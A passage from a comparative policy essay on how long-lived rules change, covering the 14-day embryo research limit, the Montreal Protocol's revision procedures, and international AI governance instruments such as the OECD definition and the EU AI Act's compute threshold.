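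A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock chose the same day for different reasons in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). According to Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, the committee wanted to be certain that no embryo could feel pain, so it set the limit a few days before neural development begins at around day 17. It also gave weight to the primitive streak, a structure that appears at about day 14 or 15, just before the embryo forms its head-to-tail axis. Before the streak appears, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet a single definite individual.

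These reasons are real, but they do not single out day 14. The committee could have subtracted two days instead of three, and other experts preferred much later limits. The Spectator (1984) reported that a leading embryologist had suggested 30 to 40 days and that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed 18. However, *Law reform proposals 14-day rule* (Taylor, 2024), a paper for the British regulator, gives the College's figure as 28.

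Warnock's committee accepted that any law would be a compromise. In Taylor's summary, the committee held that people would never agree on the ethical status of the embryo and that imperfect legislation was better than none. Chan argues that having some limit, backed by criminal penalties, mattered more than the exact day.

Day 14 became a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. The days are easy to count, and a researcher can see the primitive streak through a microscope.

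### How the limit spread

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 prohibits licences to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting any time the embryo spends in storage. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses each research project and inspects the laboratories.

Taylor lists 13 other jurisdictions that later adopted the limit: six in Europe (Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden), five in Asia (China, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), and Canada and Australia. Some put it in law, while China has it in ethical guidelines. Matthews and Gallego Marquez point out in *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* that no international code covers embryo research, so each country writes its own rules, and many copied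 or adapted the 14-day limit. Governments facing the same dispute probably found it easier to borrow a compromise than to negotiate a new one.

Some countries did not adopt the 14-day limit. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) reports that Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey banned research on human embryos, while Israel regulated it without a specific time limit.

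The United States never put the limit into law (Baker Institute, 2022). Researchers cannot use federal money for work on human embryos, but a privately funded laboratory could go past day 14. Matthews and colleagues found that scientists seemed to respect the limit whatever its legal status in their country, and *The beginning of becoming a human* reports that every published experiment of this kind stayed within it. Researchers who broke the rule would have had good reason not to publish, but the pattern is still decent evidence that the norm influences researchers who are not legally bound by it.

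### Three decades without a test

For most of its history the limit was easy to obey. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018), 14 days had seemed more than enough when the American board proposed the limit. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) calls the issue "truly academic" for most of the following forty years.

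The compromise was therefore lopsided, as Matthews and colleagues observe. Researchers could work legally up to day 14 and gave up only experiments they could not yet do, while opponents of embryo research gave up the complete ban they wanted. Taylor says work done under the rule helped improve IVF, and cites the British pregnancy rate per embryo transferred, which rose from 11% in 1991 to 42% in 2022 among patients aged 18 to 34.

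Until 2016, laboratory embryos had not survived much past about day 7, when an embryo normally begins to implant in the womb. That year, one team in the United States and another in Britain published methods that allowed embryos to attach to a dish and continue developing. Both teams found that an embryo could organise itself through this stage without any tissue from a mother. They ended the experiments at about day 13 because of the 14-day rule.

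Taylor notes that embryos grown in a dish to day 12 or 13 contained most of the expected cell types, but some cells clustered differently than they would in the womb. Methods have since improved, and scientists have kept monkey embryos alive past day 20, so human embryos could probably survive beyond day 14.

The rule's age makes it look harder to change than it is. Before 2016 hardly anyone stood to gain from a longer limit, so only the last ten years without a change need special explanation, not the three decades before them.

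### Proposals for a longer limit

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body, removed from its guidelines the ban on growing human embryos past day 14. The revised guidelines allow such projects to be considered case by case in a specialised scientific and ethical review, provided that the country's rules allow it and that there is "broad public support". The society did not propose a new limit, and its guidelines cannot override national law.

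Advisory bodies in several countries have since considered the question. Taylor describes the first four decisions after the ISSCR's.

| Date | Body | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ISSCR | No fixed limit, with case-by-case review where the public and the law allow it |
| 2023 | Advisory council of the French Biomedicine Agency | Keep 14 days |
| October 2023 | Health Council of the Netherlands | 28 days |
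| April 2024 | Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics | The government should look into a longer limit |
| May 2024 | Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board | 28 days, supported by nine of 15 members |
| November 2024 | HFEA | 28 days |
| December 2026 | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | 30 days |

The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that a "clear majority" of members, but not all, supported recommending a longer limit. Members wanted a fixed maximum to keep public confidence and make the rule clear to researchers. A scientist who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify it and ask for no more time than the project needed. The HFEA chose day 28 partly because researchers can use donated tissue from miscarriages and terminations to study development after that point.

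On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Within that maximum, each project would have its own limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. Allowing 30 days rather than 28 would give researchers a better chance of seeing the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing. According to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), the review also considered day 56, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, but found less public support for it.

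Only Parliament can change the British limit, and it is unclear whether it will. The Dutch government had not acted on its own council's advice by November 2024.

Reformers also have to agree on a replacement. The American and British committees reached the same number for different reasons, but the reasons behind today's proposals lead to different limits. A limit based on when donated tissue becomes available might fall at four or five weeks, as Greely suggests, while one based on the neural tube depends on how much of its closure scientists need to see. By 2024 day 28 was becoming a new focal point. The two days the Nuffield Council would add to that may help researchers, but they make it a little harder for countries to agree on one number again.

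### Embryos without a day zero

Scientists can also use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These embryo models form without fertilisation, so the 14-day count has no obvious starting day.

The primitive streak is not a reliable marker for embryo models either. Matthews and colleagues explain that a model might imitate gastrulation, the formation of the body's main layers of cells, as it appears in a real embryo at about day 17, but do so in less than 14 days and without forming a streak. A model could therefore stay within both of the rule's limits while resembling an embryo that is past them. Day 14 was always a proxy for how far an embryo had developed, much as payload and range were proxies for nuclear danger in the missile agreement.

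In 2016 the ISSCR extended its limit to cover embryo-like structures with "human organismal potential", meaning the potential to develop into a human being. Chan sees a paradox in this, because researchers might have to let a structure grow past the limit to learn whether it has that potential.

Countries differ on whether to treat embryo models as embryos. In Britain, models fall outside the existing regulations, though scientists have had a voluntary code since 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that interpreting Australian law to treat models as embryos has effectively halted the research there. The Nuffield Council wants British law to distinguish models from embryos and to ban anyone from implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction. The Dutch council would instead apply the same 28-day limit to both.

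Models also give each side of the main dispute a new argument. The French advisers opposed a longer limit for embryos because of proposals to let researchers grow some models to the equivalent of day 28. But scientists need real embryos of the same age to check a model's accuracy, so better models could increase demand for embryos older than 14 days, at least for a while.

### Trust and useful research

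Supporters of the current limit argue that keeping it unchanged earns trust. Early critics of embryo research feared that scientists would keep asking for more time, and defenders of the research often cited the 14-day rule as the safeguard. Matthews and colleagues describe the worry that moving the limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient would suggest that scientists cannot be trusted to keep a compromise.

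Supporters of a longer limit reply that people can trust a clear legal limit of 28 days as much as one of 14, if the public has a say in setting it. Chan compares the limit to a fence that lets people examine the ground on the other side before deciding whether to move the fence. Sarah Devaney, who chaired the Nuffield Council's working group, thinks having a limit has contributed enormously to public trust, but she also found public support for extending it.

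The evidence on public opinion is encouraging for reformers but thin. Most of the 70 participants in a 2023 British public dialogue supported some form of extension under strict regulation. That dialogue and the Nuffield Council's consultation of 110 people show what people may accept after hearing the arguments, which can differ from what the wider public thinks. A larger Ipsos survey in 2022 found 41% in favour and 18% against, but it asked about embryo research in general rather than a longer limit. None of this evidence shows how much trust scientists would lose if the limit were extended.

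The scientific case for extending the 14-day limit is that researchers could study the period between days 14 and 28, which they call the "black box". Many miscarriages and birth defects originate in this period, when the heart and neural tube start to form, but scientists have very little human tissue from it. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours an extension, adds that the limit discourages even projects that only approach day 14, because permission and funding are harder to get.

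Opponents answer that scientists still have plenty to learn about days 7 to 14, and that older embryos in a dish may not develop as they would in the womb. The ethicist Anna Smajdor, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, calls the benefits to patients "profoundly speculative". She recalls that scientists once promised embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases. She also objects that the public hears about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most. Her point about incentives is fair, but nobody can find out how useful the research is without doing some of it.

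The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut argues that even guaranteed benefits would not justify extending the limit. He points out that nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living volunteer, however much doctors would learn from it. The comparison will persuade only those who already think an embryo deserves similar protection, because everyone agrees that the volunteer is a person but not that the embryo is.

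The Warnock committee gave two reasons for the limit, and the one based on the nervous system has weakened. Taylor reports that embryos at days 17 and 28 have only the precursors of a nervous system, and that scientists cannot detect synchronised nerve impulses until about 20 weeks. If the aim is to prevent pain, the limit could have been much later. The other reason still holds, because an embryo cannot become twins after about day 14. For people who believe that an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation, neither reason justifies any research.

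### Why the limit has not moved

Sunk investment explains very little about why the 14-day limit is hard to change. A laboratory that wants to grow embryos to day 20 does not have to replace expensive equipment built around day 14, or wait for laboratories abroad to change too. Matthews and colleagues warn that different national limits could make international collaboration and publication harder for scientists, but this pressure is much weaker than the one that kept network operators on IPv4.

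A single country could change its 14-day limit through ordinary legislation, so the kind of blocking votes found in treaties do not explain why the limit has lasted either. But the British government has considerable control over when Parliament considers a bill, and it can leave the limit in place without ever rejecting a longer one. Ministers would also face the controversy now, while any treatments would arrive years later. Pierson uses this difference in timing to explain why politicians put off reforms.

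Changing the 14-day limit could also revive the old argument about whether to allow embryo research at all. At the HFEA's meeting in 2024, the chair stressed that members were not reopening that issue. Some opponents were already treating modest-sounding reforms as a threat to the whole settlement. For example, *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* warned that "future-proofing" the Act would abolish the time limit. Supporters of embryo research therefore have a reason to tolerate a limit they dislike, because it comes with legal permission for research up to that point.

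The best remaining explanation is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the rule because they accept how it was made. The American board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public, and Britain debated the Warnock report for six years before passing the Act. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the limit may owe much of its durability to this process. This would also explain why scientists still obey a rule they openly criticise. Researchers have published at least one proposal to move the limit every year since 2016, so the norm is not internalised in the sense of going unquestioned.

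This explanation fits compliance in the United States, but so do others. Private laboratories may fear that going past day 14 would provoke a stricter law, and until 2021 doing so would also have broken their profession's guidelines. Some may be unable to keep embryos alive much longer. If Britain adopted a 30-day limit and American laboratories then went past day 14 with no change in American law, that would suggest they had been waiting for a respected public body to approve the research.

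The 14-day limit shows that a rule can outlast the conditions it was written for even when no expensive equipment or veto protects it. It is weaker evidence that legitimacy can keep a rule in place for long, because the limit has withstood only ten years of serious pressure, about as long as it took to amend the driver rule after the first specific proposal. Most official advice since 2021 has also favoured extending the limit beyond 14 days.

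## The ozone treaty: revision built in from the start

Anyone who wants to extend the 14-day limit on growing embryos must first get a government to put it on the agenda. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, avoids this problem. The governments that negotiated it expected to change its limits, and they scheduled the first review when they signed it in 1987. Governments revised the treaty at eight meetings between 1990 and 2018.

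The ozone treaty is the strongest example of an agreement designed to be changed. But that design may explain less of the treaty's success than people usually think, because few companies made the main chemicals the treaty restricts, and most of those chemicals turned out to be fairly cheap to replace.

### A modest first target

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the layer. According to the United Nations (2018), the scientists expected this to take several decades, but in 1985 three British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer that reappeared over Antarctica every spring.

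The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. When they met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had still not established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and the first limits were cautious. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), required industrialised countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The parties could cancel the last cut by a two-thirds vote, if those in favour accounted for two-thirds of CFC use.

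The treaty required only a freeze on halons, which are used to put out fires. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the listed chemicals per person could delay all the controls by ten years.

The limits apply to amounts weighted by a rating of how much ozone each chemical destroys, so 100 tonnes of a chemical rated 0.8 count as 80. The parties can revise these ratings by the same procedure they use for the limits, whereas changing the range and payload figures in the missile agreement requires every member's consent.

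### Adjustments and amendments

The treaty has one procedure for changing the limits on chemicals it already lists and another for adding new ones. The first is called an adjustment. The current rules, in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), work as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the existing controls.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
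3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties. Six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that opposed it, unless the decision sets a different date.

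Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 others vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes, which the developing countries could supply alone, but it also needs the support of at least 21 of the 40 others. The 1987 version of the treaty instead required the countries in the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total use of the listed chemicals. The heaviest users together could therefore block an adjustment that every other country wanted. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the text of the first amendment, shows that the parties replaced this rule in 1990.

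Adding a chemical requires an amendment. The procedure comes from Article 9 of the earlier convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985):

1. Any party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the meeting.
2. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt it.
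3. Each government then decides whether to ratify. By default, the amendment takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of the parties have done so.
4. It binds only the parties that ratify it. For those that join later, it takes effect 90 days after they ratify.

With 198 parties, the default would require 132 ratifications. The parties have sometimes set a much lower threshold, such as 20 for the 1997 and 2016 amendments.

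Article 10 of the convention adds a third procedure, a form of tacit acceptance, for annexes on scientific, technical and administrative matters. An annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected. The parties could use this procedure to list products that contain CFCs, for example, but not to add a chemical without ratification, because an annex that depends on an amendment cannot take effect until the amendment does. The 1987 text also contained a sentence that could be read as letting a two-thirds vote bring new chemicals under control, but the parties deleted it in 1990.

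### Thirty years of revisions

| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 instead of halving it | Adds ten more CFCs and two solvents, and creates a fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFC use by 1996 and halon use by 1994 | Adds HCFCs, methyl bromide and HBFCs |
| Vienna, 1995 | First limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide for developing countries | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Tighter schedules | Requires licences for imports and exports |
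| Beijing, 1999 | Further changes to schedules | Adds bromochloromethane and more controls on HCFCs |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster end to HCFCs | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Adds HFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | Minor changes to the rules on HCFCs | None |

The dates for ending CFC and halon use apply to industrialised countries. HCFCs are weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced many CFCs. HFCs replaced many HCFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

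The first two adjustments cut the amount of CFCs an industrialised country could use from 1994 to 2005 by 93%, leaving aside uses the parties agreed were essential. Under the original schedule, a country that used 100 tonnes in 1986 could have used 735 tonnes over that period, at 80 tonnes a year until mid-1998 and 50 a year after that. Under the 1992 schedule, it could use 25 tonnes in each of 1994 and 1995 and then none.

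Adjustments also took effect quickly. The London adjustments of 29 June 1990 entered into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Those of December 1995 took about as long, binding every party from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' notification to governments, *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

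The parties first tightened the CFC limits less than three years after signing the treaty and eighteen months after it took effect. By comparison, amending the driver rule took about eight years from the first specific proposal.

### Reviews that nobody has to request

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and each panel has a year to report. Three panels now cover the science of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The technology and economics panel tells governments which substitutes exist and roughly what they cost.

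This makes it hard to block a reform just by never discussing it. Unlike the expert groups on the telecommunications treaty, the ozone panels report to parties that meet regularly and can change the limits.

Even when a review finds a problem, the parties may not fix it. HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making some refrigerants, and the treaty requires countries that make these refrigerants to destroy as much of it as practicable. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the panels found that emissions measured in the atmosphere were 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than countries' reports could explain. Some delegates questioned the point of asking for yet another update. A year later the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

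### Paying those who would lose

Developing countries had contributed little to the damage, and phasing out CFCs would be expensive for them. The London Amendment therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries finance. The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, the extra expense compared with carrying on as before. For example, if a refrigerator factory needs $600,000 of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund can pay for it.

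Suppose phasing out a chemical would cost a country $30 million and bring it $10 million in benefits, while the rest of the world would gain $100 million. The country would refuse if it had to pay for the phase-out itself. If other countries pay the $30 million, it gains $10 million and they still gain $70 million.

The amendment also stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help. A country that cannot meet its obligations because the money has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. The new voting rule also gave developing countries a collective veto over adjustments. On paper, the veto made adjustments harder to adopt, but it probably made it easier for these countries to accept a treaty that others could tighten.

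Governments replenish the fund every three years and argue about the amount. For 2027–2029, the technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026, the parties settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions.

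The amount is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, but countries disputed that estimate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to base its figures on what countries actually use, not on the maximum they are allowed. China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified. The $335 million left unspent gives the donors a reasonable argument, but developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030, so past spending may be a poor guide to the next three years.

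### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The treaty also made staying out costly by restricting trade with non-parties. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the listed CFCs and halons from countries that had not joined, and the London Amendment required all parties to ban exports to those countries from 1993. The parties also had to list products containing these chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties. A country that stayed out could keep trading in these goods with parties only if they found that it was complying with the controls anyway.

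These bans become more effective as membership grows. If a manufacturer sells a fifth of its exports to member countries, its government can stay outside the treaty at a modest cost. If it sells nine-tenths to them, staying out could ruin the manufacturer. The treaty used increasing returns to speed up a change. In the move to IPv6, by contrast, the first networks to switch bore the cost, and those that waited lost very little.

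The same pressure applies to amendments, because a country that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. In 1997, for example, the parties banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide, with countries that had not joined the Copenhagen Amendment.

All 198 parties to the convention have joined the protocol, and 197 of them have ratified every amendment before Kigali. The bans and the fund probably both contributed, but most countries faced both at once, so the membership figures do not show which mattered more.

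### Did the design make the difference?

The main rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to phase out. A few chemical companies made them, and some could expect to profit from selling the replacements. If so, governments might also have ended CFC use under an ordinary treaty.

The treaty's own history offers a way to test this, because the procedure has been much the same for every chemical while the availability of substitutes has varied a lot. Where substitutes are poor, progress has been much slower:

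- Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires, more than thirty years after the deadline for industrialised countries to end ordinary production, because nobody has found an effective alternative for some uses.
- Many asthma inhalers use HFCs as a propellant. New propellants are becoming available, but at a meeting in July 2026 several delegations insisted that public health and affordability must come before environmental concerns, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.
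- The treaty does not count chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on these uses.
- Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, and much of it comes from fertilised soil, so controlling it would affect farmers everywhere. In July 2026 Lesotho asked only for the panels to study it, and then withdrew the request.

The procedure clearly cannot overcome a lack of substitutes, or opposition from the many people who would have to change what they do. This is strong evidence for the rival explanation.

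But cheap substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. A company has little reason to develop a replacement for a profitable chemical unless it expects the market for the old one to shrink, and the 1987 schedule set dates for that decline. Each new substitute then allowed the panels to report that a faster phase-out was feasible, which led to tighter limits and a larger market for substitutes. The modest first target may have mattered mostly because it started this process.

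The majority vote, the feature that looks most unusual on paper, has apparently never been used. The Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026) calls voting "unprecedented in the 40 year history of the Montreal Protocol". Every adjustment therefore passed by consensus, just as a treaty that gave each party a veto would have required.

The possibility of a vote may still have influenced the parties. A government that knows others can outvote it has less to gain from holding out, so it may settle for a small concession. The parties came close to voting in 2026 over a seat on the committee that examines possible breaches, for which Russia and Czechia had both nominated themselves. The eastern European countries agreed on Azerbaijan instead, and UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that the meeting elected Azerbaijan by acclamation. The threat of a vote may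 have pushed them to compromise, but the parties had left the seat unfilled for eight months rather than vote, which suggests the threat is not very strong.

Because adjustments did not require ratification, tighter CFC limits applied to all parties within months of being agreed, and no parliament could delay them by failing to act. Nearly every country eventually ratified the early amendments, so adjustments probably saved years without changing which countries ended up bound. Those years mattered because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

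### Seven years to agree on HFCs

HFCs were a harder case. They do not deplete ozone, so they were outside the treaty's original purpose. Their use was growing by 10–15% a year as countries gave up the older chemicals. The treaty had helped create this market, and industries were investing in equipment that relied on HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), substitutes existed for many uses but not all. Negotiations took seven years and ended after an all-night session on 15 October 2016.

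The parties reached agreement by giving countries different deadlines:

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from each country's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 2019 (2020 for a few) | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| A second group of developing countries | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Most of the delay probably came from the difficulty of phasing down HFCs. Hot countries in particular worried about replacing the refrigerants in their air conditioners, and India, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were still raising such difficulties in 2025. Ratification may explain part of the delay. Supporters would have gained little by outvoting opponents who could then decline to ratify, so they had to offer terms that nearly everyone would accept. The voting rule does not explain the delay, because an amendment needs only a two-thirds majority and, unlike an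 adjustment, does not need separate majorities of developing and other countries.

Path dependence made reform easier in this case, because governments could use what they had built for CFCs to control HFCs. They already had a fund, expert panels and a system for reporting production, and they knew how to phase out refrigerants. The Secretariat argues that the ozone treaty suited HFCs better than the UN climate treaties, which deal with emissions rather than production.

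The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. By October 2026, ten years after its adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it and the other 23 were not bound by it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties to the amendment can tighten the schedule by adjustment, as happened with CFCs, but they have not yet done so.

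## Rules for artificial intelligence since 2019

Artificial intelligence has no single text that governments can tighten repeatedly, as they could with the ozone treaty. Since 2019 governments have produced a set of principles, an EU law, a human rights convention and a UN scientific panel. They have also been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. It is too early to tell how well most of these instruments will age, but some have already changed, and wording has spread from one to another.

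| Instrument | What it fixes | Who can change it | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Principles for trustworthy AI and a definition of an AI system | The members, by mutual agreement | New definition in 2023, updated principles in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding duties that grow with the risk, and a computing threshold | EU lawmakers, or for the threshold the European Commission unless lawmakers object | Later deadlines and two new bans in 2026 |
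| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | All the parties together | None |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | The General Assembly, by vote | None |
| Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | Nothing binding yet | The parties to a weapons treaty, by consensus | A new mandate in November 2026 |

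### How one definition spread

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. A month later, the G20 based its own AI principles on them. The OECD principles are soft law. Changing them requires the agreement of all members, though a member can abstain without blocking the change.

The OECD also defined an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition soon fitted chatbots badly, because they learn much of their behaviour from training data without anybody writing down an objective for it, and they produce text and pictures, which the definition did not mention. In November 2023 OECD members agreed on a new version that covers "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds content to the list of outputs.

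The first definition lasted four and a half years, and chatbots were popular only in the last of them. Revising it was easy because nobody had to rebuild equipment or give up an advantage, but changing the copies of the definition is harder.

| Text | How it describes the system's objectives |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" |
| US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | "human-defined objectives" |
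| Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | "human-defined objectives" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |

The EU was still negotiating its law in November 2023, so it could adopt the OECD's new definition. If it had finished a year earlier, it might well have enacted something close to the old one. The US Congress had already legislated, and the OECD's revision did not change the American statute.

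A shared definition saves companies from working out separately in each country whether a product counts as AI. But the European copies of the OECD definition are harder to change than the original. If the OECD revises it again, the EU will need new legislation to follow, and the Council of Europe will need the consent of every party to its convention. Many OECD members belong to one or both of these bodies and may hesitate to revise a definition that their own laws repeat. Reinterpreting the definition is easier, and the European Commission tried this in February 2025 by publishing guidelines on what it means.

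### The computing threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. No single test measures how capable a model is, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would exceed the threshold.

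This number is convenient because developers can estimate it before they start training. But it is a proxy, like the range and payload figures that brought large drones under a missile agreement. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same ability from half the computation. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2027 and would fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips would also let more companies exceed the threshold with models that nobody considers unusual. The count also leaves out the computation a model uses after release, when it reasons at length about a question.

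The drafters expected the number to go out of date, so they let the Commission amend it through a delegated act, which doesn't require new legislation. Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. An objection needs a majority of all 720 members of Parliament or a large majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the change takes effect, much as it does under the 1968 road traffic treaty. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks in question.

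The Commission appears not to have used its power to change the threshold yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that they rolled back nothing already in force. The threshold had been in force since August 2025.

In October 2023 US President Biden ordered reporting requirements for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that September California put the same threshold, in almost the same words, into a law on the most advanced models. A California department must advise every year on whether the law's definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

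### Eight months to postpone a deadline

The main change to the AI Act so far is to its timetable. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

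The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, was the first formal step towards a delay. The European Parliament (2026) adopted a text it had agreed with the Council on 16 June. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed. The rules for uses like recruitment now apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside products that already have safety rules apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

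The amendment took about eight months, while the original Act took more than three years. It gave companies that sell or use high-risk systems more time, but job applicants and others whom the rules protect have to wait, and firms that had prepared for the first deadline gained little by it.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that lawmakers postponed them without fixing this. There was a practical reason for the delay, because the standards companies were supposed to follow had not been written. Politics probably contributed too. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) attribute a wider European retreat from technology regulation to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about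 growth. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, politics will be the better explanation.

### The European convention and the UN panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its convention on AI in May 2024. The United States, which is not a member, helped negotiate it and signed it that September. The convention requires governments to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves them a lot of choice about how. For private companies, a government may either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

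The convention's wording is so general that new technology can make little of it obsolete. That is fortunate, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The unanimity rule is most likely to cause trouble with the definition taken from the OECD, because it is the convention's most technical passage.

The UN mainly contributes information. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI in a yearly report, and a Global Dialogue in which governments and others can discuss it. Neither can make rules. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

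The Assembly can change either one by vote, so their design is easy to revise, but not much depends on it. The ozone treaty's expert panels mattered because they reported to governments that had limits to adjust, and there are no such limits for the AI panel to inform. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that governments at a 2024 summit had "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious.

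The UN includes countries that the other instruments leave out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred states had joined none.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

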